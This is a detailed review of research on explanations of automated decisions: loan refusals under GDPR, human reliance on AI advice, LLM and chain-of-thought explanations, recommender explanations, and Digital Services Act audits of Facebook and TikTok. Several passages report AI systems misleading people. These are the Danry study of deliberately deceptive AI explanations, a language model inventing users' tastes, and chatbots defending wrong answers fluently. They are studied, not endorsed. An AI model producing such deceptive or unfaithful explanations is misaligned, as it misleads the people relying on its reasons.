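A justification can be persuasive without reflecting how the decision was made. Górski accepts that a judge's published reasons may differ from what moved her, such as intuition or bias. A bank's justification could likewise have little to do with its model. An appeal court can overturn a judgment whose reasons don't hold up. A borrower would need a similar remedy, such as a rule that the bank must decide again if she disproves one of its stated reasons.

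### What legal experts made of real explanations

For *The explanation dialogues*, Laura State and colleagues showed explanations to GDPR specialists. They contacted about thirty people, received nine completed questionnaires, and held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts played the legal consultant of a bank whose model had refused two customers, one correctly and one by mistake. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the whole model. Each expert also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from LORE (one for the refusal and one for an approval).

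Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The group considered the global chart inadequate for contesting a decision and split evenly on the local chart. A small majority thought the DiCE table would let a customer contest the refusal, but the group judged it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought the table was "great to make a customer happy" because it told people how to improve and reapply, but found that it didn't help in assessing discrimination.

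The experts' answers barely differed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This would make sense if Freiesleben and colleagues are right that such explanations reveal little about whether a decision is correct. Or the experts may have been judging the format, which was the same for both customers. The study had only nine participants, too few to distinguish between these readings. It also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful, and its participants were lawyers, who presumably cope better with such material than most borrowers.

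Two interviewees argued strongly for adding a justification, which supports Górski. One expert observed that these explanations mostly leave out the arguments a person would want to make. Another said a lawyer would care mainly about an efficient procedure, whether or not anyone could understand the rules.

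## How explanations affect people's reliance on automated advice

The legal specialists in *The explanation dialogues* judged how usable explanations were. Other researchers have tested what people do with an explanation when a system advises them and they make the final decision. Participants in these experiments act like a loan officer who sees a score or an Uber employee who reviews a fraud alert, rather than the rejected borrower. The results are therefore most relevant to human review, which European law relies on to catch automated mistakes.

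In the standard experiment, one group decides alone, a second also sees a system's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and make sure that some of the advice is wrong. Reliance is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns against confusing it with what people do.

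Measuring only the accuracy of decisions can miss a change in how much people rely on advice. In a hypothetical case, loan officers decide 100 applications, and the software's advice is right on 80 of them.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 76 |
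| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |

When the software is wrong about an applicant, the chance that an officer corrects the mistake has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent. The bank may see no problem, because the officers are right 76 times either way.

### Experiments with predictive models

A readable model needs no post-hoc explanation, but people still have to use what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Some also saw the formula, with a dollar value for each feature it used, while others saw only its prediction. The formula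 used either two of the features or all eight.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. Yet they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, even though copying the formula would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

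Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, and seeing the formula did them almost no harm. A warning that an application is unusual may help a loan officer more than seeing the scorecard.

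Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of them and noticed that the system alone would have done better than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help, but the system alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When a system is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more will look like an improvement.

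Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the system were about equally good. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. In the review tasks, they were offered bonuses for accuracy higher than they could reach just by copying the system. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the system was. Some also saw explanations, given as highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

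On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. People who saw the system's advice and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's preferred answer raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, much as in the invented table. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy even when the advice was wrong. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

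Highlights chosen by an expert did not do significantly better than those chosen by LIME, a post-hoc method, so the faults of such methods can't be the whole reason explanations failed to help.

Another possibility is that people don't think much about the explanations they get. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs meant to make people think first. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated system recognised the right ingredient three times in four. Some designs simply showed its suggestion and explanation. Others encouraged participants to form their own view first, for example by making them wait for the suggestion.

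The table gives the results for the 199 people in the analysis on questions where the system was wrong.

| | No advice | Advice and explanation | Advice, explanation and a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |

People who thought first did better, but still much worse than those who had no advice. No group saw advice without an explanation, so it isn't clear how much of the fall from 49 to 8 per cent came from the explanations rather than the advice itself. Participants also found the designs with the extra step more complex. When the advice was wrong and the researchers counted the whole decision, including the substitute, thinking first helped significantly only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking.

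### Empty explanations and self-reported trust

If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, an uninformative explanation should influence them as much as an informative one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research going back to 1978 in which even poor explanations changed what people believed or did.

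Results for automated advice are less clear. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared real explanations, random explanations and no explanations for three classifiers that were about 97, 76 and 3 per cent accurate. Explanations never raised reported trust, and they lowered it for the best classifier. Nobody was fooled by the worst classifier, with or without explanations. With the 76 per cent classifier, people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were real and the most mistrust when they were random, so at least in this experiment, people noticed when an explanation made no sense.

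More detailed explanations don't necessarily help. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found that the number of features shown did not affect how well people could tell which model was more accurate.

Other studies disagree on whether explanations raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations of an optimisation program raised people's trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that, for software agents, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. Trust is also a poor guide to reliance. In the first apartment experiment, people who could see the two-feature formula reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, but they didn't follow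 the predictions more closely.

### Averages over many experiments

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so it helps to average over many of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

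It did matter whether the person or the system was better at the task. In one study that used the same set-up for several tasks, a system identified birds with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 81 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the system was again 73 per cent accurate, but people managed only 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the system. If so, an experienced loan officer may not need an explanation to catch the software's mistakes, and an explanation may not be enough to help a novice catch them.

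Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* in October. It covers only generative AI, and AI agents search for the studies, extract the numbers and repeat the analysis as new work appears. The October run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison).

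This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). That could mean that explanations from generative models help people judge advice. It could equally mean that explanations lead people to follow the advice more, which would improve their results because the AI was clearly better than people at the decision tasks in the sample. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in ways besides the explanations.

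### Experiments with language models

A chatbot usually explains its answer, even when no one asks it to. The explanation gives reasons why the answer is right, but may not describe how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affected 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had used real chatbots to prepare Theta's responses, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, some with both, and some with neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

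| What came with the answer | People agreed with a right answer | People agreed with a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The high agreement with wrong answers comes partly from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also discouraged further checking. When Theta was wrong, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time after a bare answer, compared with 28 per cent after an explanation.

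Language models can also sound more confident than their accuracy justifies. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. The researchers measured how often a person was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60 per cent, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 75 to 78 per cent. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

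Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent when shown only the model's answer and its confidence level, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Danry and colleagues studied explanations written to mislead. Their 1,192 participants rated statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI system and could change their rating. If the system wrongly labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a made-up explanation added another 0.32. If the system labelled a true headline as false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and by a further 0.72 with an explanation.

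People who said they knew the subject were no better protected, and with a deceptive explanation they believed false headlines slightly more. Belief in false headlines was about a third of a point lower when the explanation, even if true, wouldn't have supported the label. The explanations came from GPT-3, which was already old by the time of publication, although the researchers had filtered its output for quality. Current models write far more fluently, so the results may understate what a deceptive system could do today.

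Newer models often show users their chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

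| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this very well, because people who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits one-sided arguments better. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so the difference between 54 and 47 per cent is roughly seven judgements. The advantage of seeing both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

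### How the two kinds of evidence compare

Explanations have raised people's reliance on automated advice in experiments without improving their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), people made predictions about census and student data with AI advice. Written explanations had no significant effect on their accuracy. People followed the advice more when it came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but the increase was smaller when the explanation was extremely persuasive, perhaps because heavy-handed explanations make people wary.

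Explanations increase overreliance less consistently than summaries of this research often imply. Bansal and colleagues found that wrong advice did harm on two of three tasks. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by under 5 percentage points and with right answers by 11. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that was not significant. Explanations in that study raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but showed no sign of helping people tell right advice from wrong. A bank whose software is nearly always right would benefit from such an effect, but the few applicants it gets wrong would be worse off.

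Explanations seem to fail differently when they are fluent text. The apartment buyers had too much detail to take in, and random explanations of a classifier made people suspicious, but a language model can defend a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the justification for Theta's answers on a scale from 1 to 7. When an explanation was the only support, they gave almost the same ratings to right answers (5.52 on average) and wrong answers (5.51).

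It is harder to say whether text is more persuasive than other formats. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the arguments that accompanied logic questions were written by people and also misled participants, so the problem isn't unique to language models. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* compared rules, visual explanations and ordinary language. All three raised overall trust, but rules significantly raised five of the six components of trust, while ordinary language significantly raised only one. That study measured trust, not reliance, and I know of no reason to expect the formats to rank the same way in how much they lead people to rely on wrong advice.

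### When explanations helped

Sources were the most useful addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, and people rated right answers as better supported than wrong ones. A source lets readers check an answer without knowing the subject. Contradictions similarly helped readers spot wrong answers without knowing the subject. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at only about half. People agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers whose explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of those whose explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

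Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Providing sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers, but adding an explanation raised it almost to the level seen with a bare answer. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support, and other work showing that the value of an explanation depends on the effort it takes to use. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a small study of questions about research papers, an interface that matched each claim to its evidence made people trust the language model less but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it.

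Accurate statements of doubt can help people who have no way to check an answer. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure" for a doubtful answer), people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A loan officer deciding whether to approve or refuse has an easier choice, and could at least set aside a doubtful case for a closer look.

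A bank could apply the same principle to the explanations it gives its reviewers. A reviewer can't easily test a statement that income lowered an applicant's score by 0.125, but she can check within minutes whether the court judgment in the file belongs to this applicant or to someone else with the same name.

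## What explaining recommendations does for users

People who follow a film recommendation find out within two hours whether it was good, so researchers can compare what they expected after reading an explanation with what they thought after seeing the film. By contrast, a loan officer who follows bad advice to reject a borrower may never learn that it was bad, because nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid.

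### From past behaviour to an explanation

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, built a film recommender simple enough to follow by hand. From nearly four million ratings, a training program worked out the tastes of five typical viewers and how each would rate every film from 1 to 5. It then described each real user as a mixture of the five. The predicted rating of a film is

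$$\hat r=\sum_{k=1}^{5}h_k\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the rating that typical viewer $k$ would give the film and $h_k$ is that viewer's share of the mixture. The shares add up to 1. Suppose a man is 70 per cent a lover of dark psychological films, who would give the film a 5, and 30 per cent a thrill seeker, who would give it a 3. His predicted rating is 4.4. The system then drew three films at random from up to 20 with high scores, for variety, so even a complete account of the prediction would leave out some luck.

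Companies usually tell a user that people like him enjoyed the film, that it was recommended because he watched another one, or that it has features he likes, such as a favourite actor. They can give any of these explanations for any film, however the system chose it. In this example, "people like you" would be closest to the truth. "Because you watched" would be only indirectly true, since the man's ratings determined his mixture but the system didn't look for films similar to a particular one. The actor would have played no part in the recommendation, because the model used only ratings.

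Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, separate explanations, which have to be faithful, from justifications, which only have to be plausible. (Górski's justification of a loan refusal, discussed earlier, is more demanding, because it has to defend the decision.)

### Seven aims

Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims an explanation can have. The last column gives one way to measure each.

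| Aim | What the explanation should do | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | Test whether users know why they got an item |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | See whether users can find and correct a mistake |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | Ask users |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Compare their ratings before and after trying the item |
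| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Count clicks or purchases |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Time them |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Ask users |

These aims can conflict. If the system recommends a thriller that a user would hate, a persuasive explanation gets them to watch it, while an effective one helps them decide not to. Transparency can reduce trust, for instance if the user learns that the system chose the thriller because of a film they slept through. A full account of the system also takes longer to read, which reduces efficiency. An explanation can be useful without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" may help a user decide whether to watch a film, but it doesn't describe how the system picked it.

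The right under European law to contest a decision depends mainly on transparency and scrutability. A platform that earns money from viewing time or sales has more to gain from persuasiveness than from either.

### Selling an item or helping someone judge it

In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl showed 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation to 78 users of the website MovieLens, and asked how likely they would be to see the film. According to Manderlier and colleagues, simple explanations, such as a chart of ratings or a statement of the system's past accuracy, were more persuasive than abstract ones. Mentioning a favourite actor was also persuasive, but Tintarev and Masthoff note that people's reactions varied widely. The experiment measured only willingness to watch, so a chart could have scored well by persuading people to see films they would then dislike.

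Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested for this in 2005, using books. People rated a book after seeing only an explanation, then rated it again after reading online reviews, which stood in for reading the book. If the two ratings matched, the explanation had given them an accurate idea of the book. A chart of similar readers' ratings, the kind that had been so good at winning people over, made them expect too much. Explanations based on keywords from the book, or on the reader's own earlier ratings, gave them more accurate expectations.

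Tintarev and Masthoff used the same before-and-after method to test whether tailoring explanations to the user makes them work better. Participants said which features mattered to them, then saw randomly chosen items, good and bad, with a generic message (such as the film's place in a popularity list), a description of ordinary features, or a description of the features they cared about. They read reviews instead of trying the item in the first three experiments and watched short films in the fourth. They rated items from 1 to 7, and a smaller change between the two ratings means a more accurate first impression.

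| Experiment | People | Change in rating, ordinary features | Change in rating, personal features | Score for explanation, ordinary features | Score for explanation, personal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films | 48 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

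Tailoring the explanations made people's judgements of cameras significantly less accurate, although they liked the tailored explanations significantly better. The first two film experiments showed the same pattern, but their differences in accuracy could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, tailoring made no clear difference to accuracy or liking, perhaps because few participants recognised the actors and directors mentioned in the explanations.

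With cameras, people declined to give a first rating 16.7 per cent of the time after an ordinary description and 1.6 per cent after a tailored one. Tailoring made them more willing to rate a camera but less accurate. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the ordinary description always gave the camera's type, brand and price, which a small panel of university staff and photographers had picked as the most important features. A description tailored to a buyer who cared most about zoom and weight might have left out the price.

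Some results are more favourable to explanations. Participants declined to rate a short film 35.6 per cent of the time when they saw only its title, compared with 15.9 per cent once they had an explanation. The generic message for cameras was a chart of customer ratings, nearly all of them good. It didn't inflate people's own ratings as Bilgic and Mooney's chart had, although Tintarev and Masthoff expected it to. Several participants wrote that they learned little from so few reviews, or from such uniformly good ones.

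### What people's opinions of an explanation measure

Asking people about an explanation is easier than having them try the item. Balog and Radlinski asked about all seven aims in one study. Participants described their taste in films. Paid online workers then recommended films to them and wrote explanations, each with one of the aims in mind. Other workers picked the best explanations, and the participants rated those on every aim.

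In Balog and Radlinski's study, ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, while transparency and scrutability were less closely tied to the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bilgic and Mooney's finding that an explanation could be persuasive and still mislead, because people gave their ratings as soon as they had read the explanation and hadn't seen about half of the films. Someone who has just become keen on an unfamiliar film can easily believe that the explanation helped them judge it.

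Some participants saw a plot summary from a search engine instead of an explanation of why the film was recommended. When people judged one film at a time, the summary scored 3.24 out of 4 for trust, almost the same as the best explanations (3.25), but its transparency score of 2.76 was the lowest of all. A company that surveyed its users only about trust would have no reason to replace the summary with an explanation.

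### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a different explanation for every user and item. Manderlier and colleagues used one to write explanations for their film recommender and tested them on 326 students and university staff. One group got no explanation, and the others got one based on the five typical viewers, on films the participant had rated highly, or on both.

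People rated the explanations based on past films as slightly more transparent than those based on typical viewers, although the system had used typical viewers to make its choice. This is weak evidence of how users would react to a real description of the recommendation model, because the researchers had told the language model to arouse curiosity and not to mention the recommendation model's method or weights. One of the resulting texts read like an advertisement, recommending *Jurassic Park* for its epic action and its reflections on human ambition.

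The explanations didn't make people like the recommended films more. People who received an explanation tended to agree that it made them more likely to watch, but the group without explanations couldn't answer that question, so there is no baseline for comparison.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with no factual basis. Their recommender follows links between films, so it might suggest *Dark Water* to someone who had watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model wrote explanations from different amounts of information, and 216 people rated five of the resulting types on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness, using a scale from 1 to 5.

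The top-rated explanations, which averaged 3.63, came from a prompt that contained neither the link nor the user's viewing history. The prompt asked for a text that would make the system more transparent to a layperson. When the language model had no information about a user's tastes, it made them up. Explanations written only from the actual link had the lowest average rating, 3.12.

This result doesn't prove that people prefer invented explanations. Explanations based on a real viewing history scored nearly as well (3.49), and people generally rated longer texts higher, while explanations based on the link alone averaged about one sentence. Participants were also judging recommendations generated for other people. A user who has never watched a western will notice if an explanation says he loves them, but he is less likely to notice a false statement about how the system works.

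Many developers evaluate explanations without asking users. They use measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an explanation shares with a reference text. Wardatzky and colleagues point out that researchers often use a review written by the user as the reference, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare against. Suppose a man's review praises a film's "moving story and great acting". An explanation with the same words would score well even if the system had recommended the film because it was popular in his city. The score would also not show whether the explanation had helped him choose.

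*Recommender Systems Under European AI Regulations* notes that user studies are relatively rare, probably because of their cost, and that automated tests have no agreed standard. Using language models as judges is cheap, but the fourteen models that rated the explanations in Wardatzky and colleagues' study also ranked the ones based on the real link last. The researchers conclude that neither people nor language models reliably notice false content, and advise developers to check the facts separately.

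### Who learns from an explanation

A good explanation can help people understand a recommender system. Wang's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Is explanation the cure?* (2026), measured both how well people thought they understood such a system and how well they actually did. In an experiment with a film recommender, people understood most when a text combined a general account of the system with the reason for the particular recommendation. Either part alone was less effective. The combined text also raised trust modestly, but not when Wang added illustrations.

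Wang also tracked eye movements and found that people who looked at an explanation for longer understood the system better but didn't trust it more. A platform that judged its explanations by trust alone could miss a gain in understanding.

In Wang's second experiment, which used a news recommender, combined explanations improved understanding compared with no explanation, but mainly among people who already knew more about AI, were more skilled with it and viewed it more positively. Wang's survey found that this knowledge, skill and attitude varied with age, education and social position. A platform could therefore raise its users' average understanding while doing little for those who understand least. Wang suggests short explanations with optional detail, along with public education, since better wording alone won't remove these differences.

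### If the company chooses the explanation

Suppose a law required the video app from the start of this report to give a reason for every recommendation but let the company choose the wording. For the clip about an extreme diet, the company could write "popular with people who care about their health", "because you watched a video about running", or "users with a similar history tend to keep watching after this clip". All three might be true. The company could test each on a million users and keep the one that got the most clicks, which probably wouldn't be the third.

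The company has some reason not to oversell clips, because viewers who are often disappointed may leave. That protects the man from clips he wouldn't enjoy, but not from those he watches to the end and would rather not have seen.

The evidence that explanations manipulate users is limited. The explanations in Manderlier and colleagues' experiment didn't change how much people liked the films, and the camera buyers were wary of one-sided charts. Better evidence shows that users' approval is a poor test of whether an explanation is true or useful. A regulator who wants transparency should therefore specify what an explanation must contain, such as the inputs that contributed most to the recommendation, and check samples against the platform's own records. To help people choose, the regulator could ask for before-and-after ratings like Bilgic and Mooney's. Wang adds that requirements should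 depend on the setting, with more attention to fairness and credibility for news than for entertainment.

Giving users some control would let them do part of the checking. *Recommender Systems Under European AI Regulations* describes interfaces that let people see the factors behind a recommendation and change how much each one counts. If the app lists the running video as the reason for the diet clip, the man could remove that video from his history and see whether the diet clips stop.

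## What platforms tell users about their recommender systems

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain how their recommender systems work in general (a global explanation), but not why they showed a user a particular video (a local explanation). It requires local explanations only for advertisements. Some platforms also give reasons for individual videos, and researchers have tested whether those reasons are true.

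### The duties in the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small companies, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must give at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, with reasons for their relative importance. They must also list any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from where the recommendations appear. These rules cover feeds, search results and shop listings, but it is less clear whether the Act covers chatbots.

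*DSA decoded #10* (2026), a note by the law firm Freshfields, points out that a platform doesn't have to list every parameter or publish its weights. Article 27 also doesn't require it to create any options for users. Reviglio and Fabbri observe in *Navigating the Digital Services Act* that a smaller platform with only one recommender system has no control to provide, so it can avoid work by offering no choice.

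Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means evaluating people automatically from their personal data, for instance to predict their interests. A list of the most popular videos in the country would probably meet this requirement.

Other articles give information to different people.

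| Provision | Who gets the information | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | The person who sees an advertisement | Who is behind it, who paid, the main targeting parameters and how to change them |
| Article 27 | Any user | The main parameters of the recommender system and the options for changing them |
| Article 37 | The public and regulators | The findings of a yearly independent audit of each very large service |
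| Article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Internal data; regulators can also ask how the system works and how the company tested it |
| Article 72 | The European Commission | The contents and workings of databases and algorithms |

The idea of disclosing main parameters comes from a 2019 EU regulation that protects businesses selling through platforms. Marketplaces must tell traders what determines their ranking and why, including whether they can pay for a better position. A hotel owner who learns that good photographs improve her ranking can decide whether to hire a photographer. Users may find such information harder to act on, but it can reveal whose interests a ranking serves. Airbnb, for example, has stated that its search ranking uses more than 100 signals and helps new listings show up well. That helps new hosts get started, but it isn't necessarily what a traveller looking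 for the best flat wants.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

Facebook had a "Why am I seeing this?" button on advertisements years before the Act. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested it in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They recruited 35 volunteers, whose browsers collected 26,173 advertisements and the explanations that came with them. They then ran 135 advertising campaigns of their own, promoting holidays, and 96 of these reached at least one volunteer. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting criteria, they could check Facebook's explanations against them.

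Facebook never named more than one targeting criterion, even when the researchers had used two or three. If the criteria were of the same type, it named the one that applied to the most users. For an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it would name only video games. An advertiser could therefore probably hide a sensitive criterion by adding a more common one of the same type. If the criterion came from a data broker, a company that collects information such as people's income or net worth, Facebook named the broker but not the criterion.

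Some explanations also suggested criteria that the advertiser hadn't chosen. In 65 campaigns where the researchers set no location, Facebook still told users in every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near a particular place, which was always the user's own location. Because Facebook wrote only that this "may" be a reason, the statement wasn't strictly false, but Andreou and colleagues reasonably call it misleading. Their volunteers were colleagues and relatives rather than a representative sample, but a single counterexample is enough to show that explanations aren't always complete.

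Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since made it easier for advertisers to let its AI choose the audience. When they do, an explanation that lists the advertiser's criteria contains little information. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. Of the advertisements for local services or events, 67 per cent came with only generic reasons, such as the user's age, language and presence in the United States. A woman who saw an advertisement for a dentist in her town might learn only that the dentist wanted to reach American adults. The researchers couldn't confirm that AI had chosen the audience for these advertisements, because Facebook doesn't disclose this.

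Castleman and Korolova also tested whether users could act on what they learned. They asked a randomly chosen half of participants to choose "See less" for advertisements about either parenting or weight control. The table shows the share of each group's advertisements that concerned the topic, counting loosely related ones as half.

| Topic and group | Before | About a week after the choice |
|---|---|---|
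| Parenting, chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The figures rose in three of the four groups, perhaps because the researchers had asked participants with no relevant advertisements to visit relevant websites. For both topics, the difference between people who chose "See less" and those who didn't was in the intended direction but not statistically significant. Only 46 people chose "See less" for parenting and 28 for weight control. The study therefore gives no good evidence that "See less" works, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

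### TikTok's reasons for showing a video

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested TikTok's explanations without access to its model, by checking what the company told users about their own behaviour. They ran automated accounts, so they knew exactly what each account had done. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, the reasons TikTok may give include what a user has watched, liked, shared, searched for or commented on, the accounts they follow, and what is popular in their region.

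TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Many other reasons also conflicted with the accounts' activity. Explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) cite the audit as finding that up to 40 per cent of explanations were incorrect, which was one reason they ignored TikTok's explanations in their own study of its advertisements.

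This kind of test can show that a stated reason is false, but it can't confirm that the reason led to the recommendation. If an account has liked running videos and TikTok gives that as the reason for a new clip, the statement about the account is true, but the likes may have had nothing to do with the recommendation. The share of unfaithful explanations could therefore be higher than the share of provably false ones.

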